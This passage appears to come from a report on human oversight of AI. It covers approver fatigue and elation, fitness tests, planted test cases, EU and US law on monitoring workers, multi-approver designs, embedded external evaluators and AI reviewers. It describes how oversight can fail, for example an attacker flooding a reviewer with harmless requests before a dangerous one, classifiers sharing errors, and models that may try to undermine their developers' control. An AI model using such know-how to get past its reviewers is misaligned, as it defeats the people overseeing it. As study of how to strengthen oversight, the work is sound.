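Workload may explain much of the contradiction. In the 2004 study, the hospital divided the work among four first-year doctors instead of three during the shorter schedule. In ROSTERS, each resident had an average of 8.8 patients on the shorter schedule, about 31% more than the 6.7 on the longer one. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the shorter schedule no longer led to more errors. The results also varied by hospital, with errors on the shorter schedule falling at one, staying about the same at two and rising at three.

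Shorter shifts may still have been harmful in practice, despite the adjustment. A hospital that shortens shifts without hiring more doctors gives each doctor more patients, so the extra workload is a result of the policy. The adjustment also does not show that shorter shifts would have reduced errors if the hospitals had hired enough staff.

FIRST and iCOMPARE kept the same limit of 80 hours a week on average under both policies, so they compared ways of arranging the hours more than different totals. They therefore do not show that long hours are safe. Deaths and serious complications are also a crude measure of a resident's judgement, since a nurse or senior doctor may catch a mistake before it harms anyone. But this is a reason for optimism about oversight, because an organisation with good backup can apparently tolerate some impairment in individuals.

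### The cost of handing over

Shorter shifts also mean more handovers, in which a doctor going off duty briefs the next one on each patient. Suppose a patient stays for five days, and each handover has a 5% chance of losing an important fact. With one handover a day, the chance of losing at least one fact is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. With two a day it is 40%, and with three a day 54%. The 5% is invented, and a later doctor might rediscover the fact, but the risk rises with each handover even if every doctor is well rested.

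The FIRST trial found signs of this trade-off. Among surgical residents, 7% of those on the flexible policy reported having to leave during an operation, compared with 13% of those on the standard policy. Residents on the flexible policy were also less likely to report handing over patients with unresolved problems.

Better handovers can reduce medical errors. Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine hospitals before and after residents learned a structured way to hand over patients. Errors fell by 23%. The study had no randomised control group, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

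Appendix G described the same problem at NASA, where the people who know most about a launch are valuable on duty but get tired if they are kept there. In aviation, a replacement may already be on board. The FAA allows a captain who is too tired to continue to hand command to a rested first officer, who flies to the destination. This works because both are qualified pilots who know the flight. By contrast, a deputy at an AI company might need days to understand a risk report that the chief executive has followed for months.

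### A few decisions a year

A tired executive deciding whether to release an AI model can usually go home and decide the next day, whereas a tired doctor whose patient needs treatment at three in the morning has to either continue or hand over. Because the same executive makes the decision after resting, no knowledge is lost in a handover. Waiting would do more harm in an emergency, such as when deciding whether to shut down a dangerous model that was already running.

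A delay helps only if people use it to rest. NASA's managers gained an extra day when they called off the launch on 27 January, but they had already lost sleep because of that attempt, and they spent the evening in a teleconference. Appendix G warned that managers are more likely to lose sleep when a launch is repeatedly postponed and quickly attempted again. It suggested that managers not do launch duty and office work on the same day. An AI company could similarly clear an executive's other meetings on the day of a release decision.

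Limits on working hours would be hard to apply to executives, who have no shifts and can work wherever they have a phone. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue* explains that a nuclear plant need not count unscheduled calls at home as working hours if they total no more than about 30 minutes during a break, but calls on a launch night would easily exceed that. A signed statement of fitness would be easier to introduce, since an executive already has to approve the release. It would at least make executives consider whether they were fit to decide, even if they judged this badly.

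Fatigue risk management would help little with the release decision itself, because a company makes too few such decisions to learn from them as an airline learns from its flights. For the same reason, the company could not run its own version of the ROSTERS trial on its executives and would have to rely on evidence from other jobs.

The hospital trials apply more directly to testers, who have a large and continuous workload. Suppose a company cuts their week from 90 hours to 60 but keeps the same tests and launch date. Each tester would have to do 50% more work per hour or skip some tests. To avoid the problem the ROSTERS hospitals ran into, the company would also have to hire more testers or postpone the launch.

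## Can an approver's condition be measured, and is it lawful to do so?

A signed statement of fitness relies on approvers to notice their own impairment, and people who have slept badly for weeks often don't. An employer could test approvers instead. Some tests detect sleepiness fairly well, but elation is much harder to detect, and no instrument measures whether a person is too excited to judge a risk. European Union law may allow an employer to use AI to detect a worker's fatigue, but it generally prohibits using AI to detect excitement.

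### Questions and reaction tests

The cheapest method is to ask approvers how sleepy they feel, how long they slept and what mood they are in. Their answers can reveal things a sensor would miss, such as delight at a test result or worry about a sick child. But an approver who knows that a bad answer will delay a launch can easily give a better one. Self-report is also a poor safeguard against elation, because a person may accurately report feeling wonderful and see no reason to postpone the decision.

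Alertness is harder to fake on a reaction test. The usual choice is the psychomotor vigilance task, the button-pressing test from the sleep experiments. *Sensitivity and Validity of Psychometric Tests for Assessing Driving Impairment* compared nine tests during and after a night without sleep. The vigilance task was among the four with the largest effects, all at least 0.70, which is fairly large by convention. When the volunteers drove on a highway after the sleepless night, their weaving within the lane increased about as much as it does at a blood alcohol level of 0.5 to 0.8 grams per litre, a range that includes the legal limit in many countries. Researchers have no comparable benchmark for elation.

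The test that best detects fatigue may not be the most relevant to oversight. *Occupation-Induced Fatigue and Impacts on Emergency First Responders*, a review, reports that the vigilance task was more sensitive to fatigue than a go/no-go task. But the go/no-go task measures the ability to hold back a habitual response, which is closer to what an approver has to do. Neither task involves weighing evidence, so a good score on either would only weakly suggest that someone was fit to assess a risk report.

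The standard ten-minute version is also long for a busy approver. Mollicone, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test*, studied air ambulance crews who tested themselves for three minutes at various points during their duty. The researchers set the failure threshold at 12 errors, counting both lapses and presses before the signal. A shorter test gives a tired person less time to lapse, and *Decreased psychomotor vigilance of female shift workers after working night shifts* acknowledges that the three-minute version may be less sensitive, although earlier work had judged its accuracy acceptable.

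That study tested hospital workers in the early morning after night shifts and in the afternoon after day shifts, so the time of day may have affected their scores. Similarly, a company that tested approvers only at midnight before a launch couldn't tell whether lost sleep or the late hour had slowed them down, though either might be a reason to wait.

### Trackers, cameras and sensors

A sleep tracker, usually worn on the wrist, estimates sleep from movement and often heart rate. An employer can feed the tracker's data into a biomathematical fatigue model, which predicts how alert a person will be. The most common kind of model combines a person's hours of sleep and wakefulness with the daily rhythm of the body clock. It would predict much lower alertness at 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m. for someone who got up at 7 a.m., because they would have been awake for 20 hours instead of eight and their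 body clock would be near its low point.

Both steps can introduce errors. A tracker may record a person who is lying still as asleep. A standard model predicts the alertness of an average person, although people differ widely in how much sleep loss impairs them. It would also make the same prediction whether an approver had spent the day resting or reviewing two hundred commands. The model's main advantage is that it can predict alertness in advance, so a company could enter the schedule for a launch and see when its approvers were likely to be least alert.

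Eye-closure systems, developed largely for drivers, use a camera to measure the share of time a person's eyelids are mostly closed. They suit people who have to watch something continuously. But an approver could be short of sleep and judging badly long before their eyes began to close, and a camera might mistake a glance at the keyboard for drowsiness.

In *Multimodal Physiological and Behavioral Measures to Estimate Human States and Decisions*, Neubauer, Schaefer and colleagues (2020) reviewed a wider range of sensors for the US Army. These sensors measure brain waves, heart activity, sweating, eye movements and facial expressions as signs of fatigue, stress and workload. Nobody can observe these states directly, and different signs of the same state do not always agree closely. Neubauer and colleagues therefore recommend combining several sensors and using existing knowledge of how each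 signal relates to each state.

Combining sensors helps when they make different mistakes, but less when several of them respond to the same thing. A fast heartbeat and sweaty hands both indicate arousal, and an approver could have both from elation, fear or running upstairs.

It would also be hard to train software to recognise harmful elation. Neubauer and colleagues point out that machine learning usually needs a lot of data, often with accurate labels. Researchers can collect examples of sleepiness by keeping volunteers awake all night, but to collect examples of people who are too excited to judge well, they would need to know when excitement impairs judgement. Experiments on elation have not settled whether it usually does.

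### Emotion in the face and voice

Some companies sell software that infers emotions from faces or voices. In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged the science behind such products in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They concluded that people express the same emotion differently across cultures, situations and individuals, and that similar facial movements can express different emotions. For example, a person may scowl from anger or concentration.

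Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a later study in which famous actors portrayed the same emotion with a variety of faces, and similar faces did not reliably express the same emotion. If each emotion had its own expression, the actors would have scowled whenever they portrayed anger and at no other time. Actors may avoid obvious expressions for artistic reasons, so the study can't establish how often ordinary people scowl when they are angry. But actors want an audience to understand them, while an approver in a meeting may be trying to look calm, which could make the approver's emotions harder to read.

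Even if software could recognise excitement perfectly, an employer would still have to know whether the excitement had changed the approver's judgement, and by how much. Two people could be equally excited about a model, and one of them might still read every page of the risk report.

### What a failed test means

Suppose 10% of approvers are impaired on a given day, and a test flags 80% of them and 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 approvers, the test would flag 80 of the 100 who are impaired and 90 of the 900 who are not. Only 80 of the 170 flagged approvers, or 47%, would be impaired.

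The result depends heavily on how common impairment is. The table holds the test's accuracy constant and varies only the share of approvers who are impaired.

| Share of approvers impaired | Impaired approvers flagged per 1,000 tested | Other approvers flagged per 1,000 tested | Share of flagged approvers who are impaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 30% | 240 | 70 | 77% |

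A failed test is therefore stronger evidence of impairment at the end of a launch sprint than in a quiet week. An employer could retest everyone who failed. In the 10% case, if the two results were independent, 64 impaired approvers and nine others would fail both times, so 88% of those flagged would be impaired. But retesting would miss 36 impaired approvers instead of 20. The results would probably not be independent, since a person with naturally slow reactions is likely to fail twice.

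Whether 47% is good enough depends on how a flag is used. If a colleague takes over the approver's requests for the afternoon, a mistaken flag does little harm. If a flag goes on someone's record or affects their pay, a test whose flags are wrong more often than right would be hard to defend. When two fit executives decide on a release, the same test would wrongly flag at least one of them 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). That might be acceptable if a wrong flag only delayed the release by a day, but not if it left lasting doubt about an executive's competence.

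### Planted test cases

An employer could instead measure an approver's mistakes directly with planted test cases, which have known answers and are mixed in with real cases. For action approvals, the software could occasionally display a dangerous command and discard it if the approver said yes. It could also display safe commands that look alarming. The employer could then estimate misses and false alarms separately, and so distinguish a loss of sensitivity from a change in the stopping threshold.

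Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers used the same idea, but each tester saw only one dangerous command. That is enough to estimate how often a group fails, but not to tell whether a particular person is impaired that day. The approver in the earlier examples misses 16% of dangerous cases when rested and 50% when impaired. If the employer plants five dangerous commands a day and flags anyone who misses at least two, it will flag this approver on about 81% of impaired days and about 18% of rested ones. With ten commands and a threshold of at least four misses, the figures are about 83% and 6%. A busy approver could therefore be tested fairly well every day during their normal work.

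The method can also detect harm from elation without detecting elation itself. An approver who misses four out of ten planted commands is unreliable that day whether they are tired, bored or overjoyed, and someone else can take over. The employer would still need to find out why the approver missed them before they could prevent it from happening again.

Planted cases must be realistic, or approvers will learn to recognise them and be careful only with those. Planting ten dangerous commands among a hundred requests also makes danger much less rare, which may keep approvers more alert. The measured miss rate could then be lower than it was before the tests began, and it might rise again if the employer stopped testing.

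This approach doesn't suit release decisions. Executives make so few of them that ten planted risk reports would outnumber several years of real ones. Staff would need a long time to write a convincing report on a model that didn't exist, and the executives would know which models the company was training. A borderline release also has no agreed right answer to score a decision against. A company could more easily plant a serious error in one section of a draft report, see whether the reviewers found it, and correct it before the executives read the report. That would test how carefully the reviewers read, but not how well an executive weighs ambiguous evidence.

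### The European ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect in February 2025. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the European Commission's *AI Act* page still lists emotion recognition at work among nine prohibited practices.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out how the Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the ban (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

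The Act's preamble lists excitement as an emotion but treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain. Software that detects fatigue in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents therefore falls outside the ban. The same reasoning should apply to a camera that checks whether an approver is drowsy. If its software also inferred that the approver was excited, the employer would need one of the exceptions.

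The European Commission applies the ban only to inferences from biometric data, which include facial expressions, posture, voice and typing rhythm, but not written text. An employer could therefore use AI to search approvers' chat messages for signs of excitement without breaking this particular rule. The method would be crude, since people often write "amazing" about things that barely interest them.

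In the Commission's view, the safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, and the monitoring must be strictly necessary. An employer may not use AI to monitor stress in general or to look for burnout or depression. It may measure stress or poor concentration where these pose a specific danger, such as when people work with dangerous machines or chemicals, but may not use the data to assess their performance.

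An AI company could argue that a release decision endangers life if the model might help someone build a biological weapon. The argument would be much weaker for a programmer whose mistake might delete a database. Even in the first case, the company would have to show that nothing less intrusive would work, and a court might ask why it didn't wait a day or add another approver. The evidence that software can recognise emotions is weak, which would also count against the company.

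The guidelines also permit emotion recognition for personal training if the results are not shared with human resources staff and do not affect the person's job. An approver might be able to study their own reactions this way, but the employer could not use the results to decide who approves a model.

Some of the ban's boundaries are unclear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not distinguish between emotion and mood, and that fatigue can produce expressions that look like emotions. It is also unclear whether the ban covers a product that infers emotions only as a secondary function. A company that used such a product to transcribe a release meeting might break the law without intending to monitor anyone.

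Emotion recognition that the Act permits is still high-risk AI. So are AI tools for managing workers, which could include a fatigue detector that decides who may approve requests. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for these high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027.

### Health data in Europe

A system that the AI Act does not ban must still comply with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids employers from processing health data unless a specific exception applies, and an employee's consent is rarely enough.

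A Dutch case from 2016, before the GDPR applied, involved two companies that had given their staff wearable devices that tracked physical activity and sleep. According to Data Protection Report's *Dutch DPA employers may not process employee health data from wearables* (2016), the Dutch regulator classed the data as sensitive, and both companies agreed to stop. Privacy International's *Dutch Data Protection Authority bars employee health monitoring* adds that employees' consent made no difference, because they could not freely refuse an employer with power over them. An employer could still give people the devices as gifts. European regulators repeated the point about consent in a 2017 opinion, which the law firm Alston & Bird summarises.

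One of the GDPR's exceptions allows health professionals to assess whether an employee is fit for work. Depending on national law, a company might therefore have an occupational doctor examine an approver's sleep data and report only whether the person was fit to decide that day.

Analysing people's emotions can be unlawful even if the resulting data does not count as health data. In 2022, the Hungarian regulator found that Budapest Bank had broken the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers from their voices. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the regulator treated the results as ordinary personal data. The regulator still ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, and stressed that an employer must take account of its employees' subordinate position.

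### Medical examinations in the United States

In the US, the main restriction comes from the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. An employer may require a current employee to take a medical examination only if it is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". The EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees* (2000) explains that this rule protects every employee, with or without a disability. The employer normally needs objective evidence that a medical condition will prevent a particular person from doing the job or make them dangerous. Knowing that an approver was up late before a launch would probably not meet that standard.

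Employers can require regular medical examinations for some jobs that affect public safety. The EEOC's *Questions and Answers* gives police officers, firefighters and airline pilots as examples. An AI company might argue that a person who approves frontier models has a similar job, because a mistake could harm far more people than a pilot's could. But even the EEOC's rule on asking about medication does not cover a fire department's office staff, and reading risk reports is office work. It is uncertain which comparison a court would find more convincing.

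One factor the EEOC considers in deciding whether a test is a medical examination is whether it measures how well someone performs a task or how their body responds to it. Counting the dangerous commands an approver catches measures performance, whereas recording their heart rate at the same time measures a bodily response. The EEOC does not regard tests for poor judgement or poor impulse control as medical, but it does regard a test as medical if it is designed to find out whether a mental impairment is causing someone's slow thinking. The vigilance task is harder to classify because it measures performance but an employer would use it to look for impairment.

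In December 2024, the EEOC's *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws* (2024) warned employers that blood pressure monitors, eye trackers and brain-wave tests might count as medical examinations. The agency removed this fact sheet from its website early in 2025, after a change of leadership, as Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) reports. The ADA did not change, so employers that rely on the withdrawal would be taking a risk.

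The table applies these European and American rules to each method. Several entries are judgements about how the rules would probably apply, because neither set mentions people who approve AI.

| Method | EU ban on inferring emotions | US limits on medical examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Asking approvers how they feel | Does not apply if no AI infers the answer | General questions allowed |
| Vigilance test | Does not apply to fatigue | Unclear |
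| Sleep tracker | Does not apply to sleep or fatigue | Likely to apply |
| Eye-closure camera | Does not apply to fatigue | May apply |
| Emotion from face or voice | Applies unless an exception covers it | Unclear |
| Planted test cases | Does not apply | Unlikely to apply |

### Objections to monitoring approvers

A sleep tracker records employees at home and may reveal much more than an employer needs to know. The EEOC described how an employer might use heart rate, temperature and fatigue data to infer that an employee was pregnant, and then dismiss her. Supporters of monitoring can reply that pilots and nuclear plant workers already accept checks on their fitness for work because their mistakes could kill people. That argument is strongest for tests that measure fitness accurately and reveal little else. A three-minute reaction test whose score is deleted the next day would reveal less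 than a tracker that records every night for months.

Monitoring could also exclude people who do the job well. Someone with narcolepsy or depression might often fail a reaction test and still catch more dangerous commands than their colleagues. An employer that monitors for elation might suspect someone with bipolar disorder even when they are well. According to the EEOC, employers often used health information in the past to exclude people with conditions such as mental illness who were able to do the job. Comparing people with their own usual scores would help someone who is always slow, but it would not correct a sensor that works less well on dark skin. Planted test cases are fairer in principle, because they measure the work itself, and the EEOC regards actual performance as the best measure of ability.

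People who want to keep working will also try to pass. If a test catches impairment 80% of the time and each result is independent, an impaired approver who can take it three times has a 49% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8³). They could also score badly on purpose when rested, so that a later bad score looked normal. A strong coffee might restore their reaction times without undoing the effect of lost sleep on their choices. Planted cases are harder to cheat, since the simplest way to do well is to read every command carefully. An approver could still refuse anything suspicious, but this would increase their false alarms on the safe planted commands.

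More seriously, monitoring may lead people to hide distress. An approver with severe insomnia may avoid seeing a doctor if they could lose their role over a diagnosis, and their condition could then get worse. The European Commission also warns that continuous monitoring with wearables can increase stress. Confidential results and guaranteed pay, as in the US programme for staff with access to nuclear weapons, should make people more willing to admit a problem, but they may still fear for their reputation.

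Managers could also use a test against staff who disagree with them. A company that wanted to release a model might decide that a reviewer who kept objecting was too anxious or exhausted to judge it. The EEOC warned employers not to retaliate by increasing surveillance of staff who assert their rights under discrimination law. Objecting to a model on safety grounds does not assert those rights, so the reviewer would need some other legal protection.

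A company could reduce this danger by letting a failed test postpone an approval but never cancel an objection. An impaired reviewer might then delay a safe model for a day, but managers could not use the test to dismiss an objection. Someone outside the launch team should also hold the results. This would matter most when testing the chief executive, because employees who depend on that person for their jobs would find it hard to insist on a test or report a failed one.

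## Should oversight monitor approvers, work around their limits, or fix other causes first?

An organisation that worries about its approvers' condition could test them and replace anyone who is unfit that day. Instead of testing them, it could arrange approvals so that one person's bad day does little harm. Or it could conclude that condition matters less than what approvers know, what they gain by approving, and whether they still have the skill to check the work.

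### Monitoring approvers

People judge their own state poorly when they are short of sleep or elated, so an organisation can't rely on approvers to withdraw when they should. Jobs such as flying an airliner already require fitness for duty, and a bad release could harm far more people than one crash. Monitoring would also leave a record, so after a bad approval investigators could look up how long the approver had been awake. The Challenger investigators had to piece that together from interviews.

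No known author proposes fitness checks for the executives who decide on releases, so this version of the argument only extrapolates from the rules for other jobs. Mitchell and colleagues come close to proposing such checks for people who approve an agent's actions. They suggest that a "guardian agent", a separate AI system, could watch how a person and an agent work together and alert the person when oversight weakens. They would also check whether an agent's style changes as its user tires. If its messages became longer or more confident late in a session, a tired user might be even less likely to object.

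A hypothetical example illustrates what monitoring could achieve. Suppose a company's approver misses 5% of dangerous cases when rested and 30% when impaired, and is impaired one day in five. The average miss rate is then 10% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). The company introduces a test that catches 80% of impaired approvers and wrongly flags 10% of the others, and it postpones each flagged decision until the approver has recovered. The average miss rate falls to 6%, but the company postpones 24% of its decisions, a third of them when the approver was not impaired.

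The company could reduce misses to 5% without a test by postponing every decision until the approver had rested. That would be practical for a few releases a year, but not for a developer who answers a hundred requests a day. Monitoring is therefore most useful for action approvals, although the argument that high stakes justify it applies mainly to releases. The example also favors monitoring by assuming a test that works. Such a test is plausible for sleepiness but not for elation, which European employers generally may not use AI to detect.

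### Two approvers and one launch sprint

A company can instead assume that approvers will have bad days and design approvals to withstand them. This requires no private data, and it can protect against states that are hard to measure, such as elation or grief. Mitchell and colleagues recommend several measures of this kind, including dividing long or high-stakes oversight into shifts, rotating people between tasks, and making sure that nobody approves work they benefit from. David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee, called for layers of backup with a similar aim. But no known author advocates the full set of measures for release decisions discussed in the next few pages, which includes a compulsory night's wait before signing.

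The simplest backup is a second approver. If two people like the one in the example can each stop a dangerous case, how much the second one helps depends on whether they have bad days at the same time.

| Who must approve | Dangerous cases that get through |
|---|---|
| One approver | 10% |
| Two approvers, always impaired on the same days | 2% |
| Two approvers, impaired independently | 1% |
| Three approvers, always impaired on the same days | 0.55% |
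| One approver and an outsider who is always rested | 0.5% |
| Two approvers who are always rested | 0.25% |

Two approvers who are impaired on the same days let through twice as many dangerous cases as two who are impaired independently, and an organisation chart would not show the difference. On their bad days, each misses 30% of dangerous cases, so 9% get past both, and those days account for nine-tenths of all the dangerous cases that get through. If an auditor tested the pair only on rested days, they would seem to miss 0.25% of dangerous cases, when the true figure is 2%.

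If a launch sprint caused the bad days, and half of the dangerous cases came up on those days instead of a fifth, the pair would let about 4.6% of all dangerous cases through.

Where a company finds its reviewers also appears to matter. In the table, replacing one of the pair with a rested outsider helps slightly more than adding a third colleague from the same sprint. These figures assume that two people in the same state make unrelated mistakes, so real approvers will probably do worse.

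### Waiting, limits and a low bar for stopping

A company can choose its release criteria before anyone has seen the test results, so that people make the difficult judgement when they are neither celebrating nor exhausted. OpenAI's executives had such criteria when they paused work on Astra. However, someone still has to judge whether an ambiguous result meets the criteria.

Waiting a night before signing gives the approver a chance to sleep. In the experiment by Schlitter and colleagues, eight hours in bed reversed the effects of one sleepless night on quick decisions. Weeks of short nights are harder to undo. Suppose an approver who is impaired today has an 80% chance of still being impaired tomorrow. Waiting one night would lower that person's expected miss rate only from 30% to 25%. A rule against signing off at the end of a sprint would help more, because the company would have to schedule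 the decision several days after the intense work ended. But if the launch date stayed the same, those days would come out of testing time.

For action approvals, a company could limit how many requests one person answers in a day. The rest would have to wait or go to another person or to software. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that divides cases between a person and an AI based on the person's workload. It assumes that the person's accuracy first improves with practice and then declines as work accumulates, so it passes more cases to the AI as the decline sets in. The system needs no sensor because it only counts work, but it therefore can't account for how much the person slept.

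An attacker might use up a reviewer's daily budget with harmless requests and then send a dangerous one. Turan notes that attackers already flood security analysts with alerts to hide their activity. In his simulation, sending the reviewer fewer actions as the load rose defended against such a flood.

Lowering the bar for stopping reduces misses but increases false alarms. In the earlier signal detection example, an impaired approver with a sensitivity of 1 and a stopping threshold of 1.0 misses half of the dangerous cases. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 cuts the misses to 31%, but the approver then stops 31% of safe cases instead of 16%. A programmer would probably switch off such a system within a day. But stopping a model release may only add another week of tests, so a company could let any one reviewer postpone a launch without proving that the model is dangerous.

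### The three-month field study

Most research on the design of oversight work concerns how overseers experience it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. As well as teaching statistics, the tutors reviewed anonymised conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to give feedback on at least five a week.

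The tutors soon found the task repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. One described correcting the assistant as "a dopamine hit", but such moments were rare. After about two months, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could filter the conversations, save some for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions in response to the tutors' feedback, so that the tutors could see its effect.

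The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. All but one rated their sense of mastery higher than before. But all but one rated their sense of connection to other people as unchanged or lower, perhaps because the sharing page had made them notice what was missing. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, and eight people are too few for statistical tests.

The study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it cannot show that more satisfying work makes oversight safer. A filter might make oversight less safe if reviewers used it to avoid dull conversations that contained a problem.

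The tutors thought the workload was manageable and objected mainly to effort that seemed pointless. One called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". A limit on approvals would not solve that problem. The tutors also lacked a common standard, and one realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can supply the standard, because someone in charge has to decide how the AI should behave. Criteria fixed in advance would therefore help rested reviewers as well as tired ones.

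An earlier study supports giving people fewer cases and choosing them better. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline answers and on the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers drew twelve design considerations from the discussions and from theories of what makes work satisfying.

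Few of the measures have faced a test on people who approve AI, and the closest evidence often comes from a different task.

| Measure | Closest known test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria fixed in advance | Yan's experiment with permission rules | People who wrote their own rules still allowed 67% of the overreach they were asked about |
| A night's delay | Sleep experiment by Schlitter and colleagues | Eight hours in bed reversed the effects of one sleepless night |
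| No sign-off at the end of a sprint | None | Unknown |
| Rested reviewers from outside | None | Unknown |
| A limit on approvals | Turan's simulation and Yan's experiment | Less danger got through in the simulation, but people with fewer prompts were no more careful |
| A low bar for stopping | None | Unknown |
| A better interface | Field study by Faas and colleagues | Tutors valued some changes, but nobody measured the errors they caught |

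### Assessors inside the companies

AI companies have recently begun to admit reviewers from outside the launch team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving employee-like access. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still redact confidential details, as it did in November, but METR was able to share its main conclusions about risk freely.

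OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations in November, each for a narrower task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will look for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. According to plans quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

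These assessors should have less reason than the launch team to want a quick release. Transluce, for example, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. But assessors who test a model shortly before its release face the same deadline as the launch team and may well work the same nights. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model at this late stage. Apollo adds that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

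Some newer plans separate assessment from launches. METR intended the review in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be periodic and independent of public releases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least once a quarter. Assessors on such a schedule would be less likely to have their worst week at the same time as the launch team, though they could still have periods of intense work. Under the pilot described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff have six weeks from early December, and the terms it lists do not include limits on working hours.

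Working in the same building could also expose assessors to the launch team's excitement. At OpenAI, they may have too little contact with employees for this to matter much. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

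This distance makes it harder for assessors to learn whether the staff are exhausted. Apollo is also not allowed to publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the team had barely slept for two weeks, the public might never find out.

The published terms also don't give assessors the power to approve or block a release. In the worked example, the rested outsider cut the danger that got through from 10% to 0.5% because the case could not proceed without that person's approval. An assessor can only warn people, and a warning helps with a release decision only if it arrives before the decision and the executives listen. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the board committee that oversees safety, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Charnock and colleagues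 consider a report to a government body as one option for escalation.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on each company to admit several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. Several teams with different methods and timetables are less likely to overlook a danger than one large team. But if a company gives them all the same incomplete documents, they may all reach the same wrong conclusion.

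### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment the automated classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers stopped 13.6%. Replacing most human decisions on action approvals with software may therefore reduce errors far more than keeping the humans rested.

AI reviewers can share errors, however, just as tired colleagues can. A dangerous command that gets past a classifier once will probably get past it for every user, at any time of day. Two reviewers that each miss 11% of dangerous commands will both miss only about 1.2% if their errors are unrelated, but 11% if they are copies of one model and always fail on the same commands. An agent and its reviewer may also misunderstand a request in the same way. In the case of the deleted branches, a reviewer built on the same model as the agent might have agreed that "clean up old branches"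 included the ones on the shared server.

A human approver could catch some of these errors, but only if they are good at spotting them. Suppose that Anthropic's testers had checked every command that the classifier allowed, and that their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. The share of dangerous commands that got through would have fallen only from 11% to about 9.5%. A person who caught 70% of what the classifier missed would have reduced it to 3.3%. Catching that many would be hard, since commands that get past a classifier may well be subtle enough to get past a person too.

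People in an organisation also have to decide whether to trust an AI reviewer. If they make that decision while tired or overexcited, a mistake could affect every approval the reviewer handles afterwards.

### Incentives, missing information and lost skill

Some researchers think the main problem is reviewers' incentives rather than their condition. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that keeping people vigilant becomes more expensive as AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a careful check takes effort worth $1 to the reviewer, and the employer pays a bonus for each error caught. A $10 bonus makes checking worthwhile if one output in ten is wrong, but the bonus has to be $1,000 if only one in a thousand is. An employer who pays less should expect even well-rested reviewers to stop checking.

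Bastani and Cachon see an advantage in AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, because people then know which tasks to check. Executives who decide on a release have a different incentive problem, because they may gain from a launch while other people would bear most of the harm.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it against other information. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems the automation missed, or followed its incorrect prompts. They made these errors about 55% of the time, even when the information they needed was in front of them. The article also warns of the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. A lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years without writing any might no longer notice a strategic omission.

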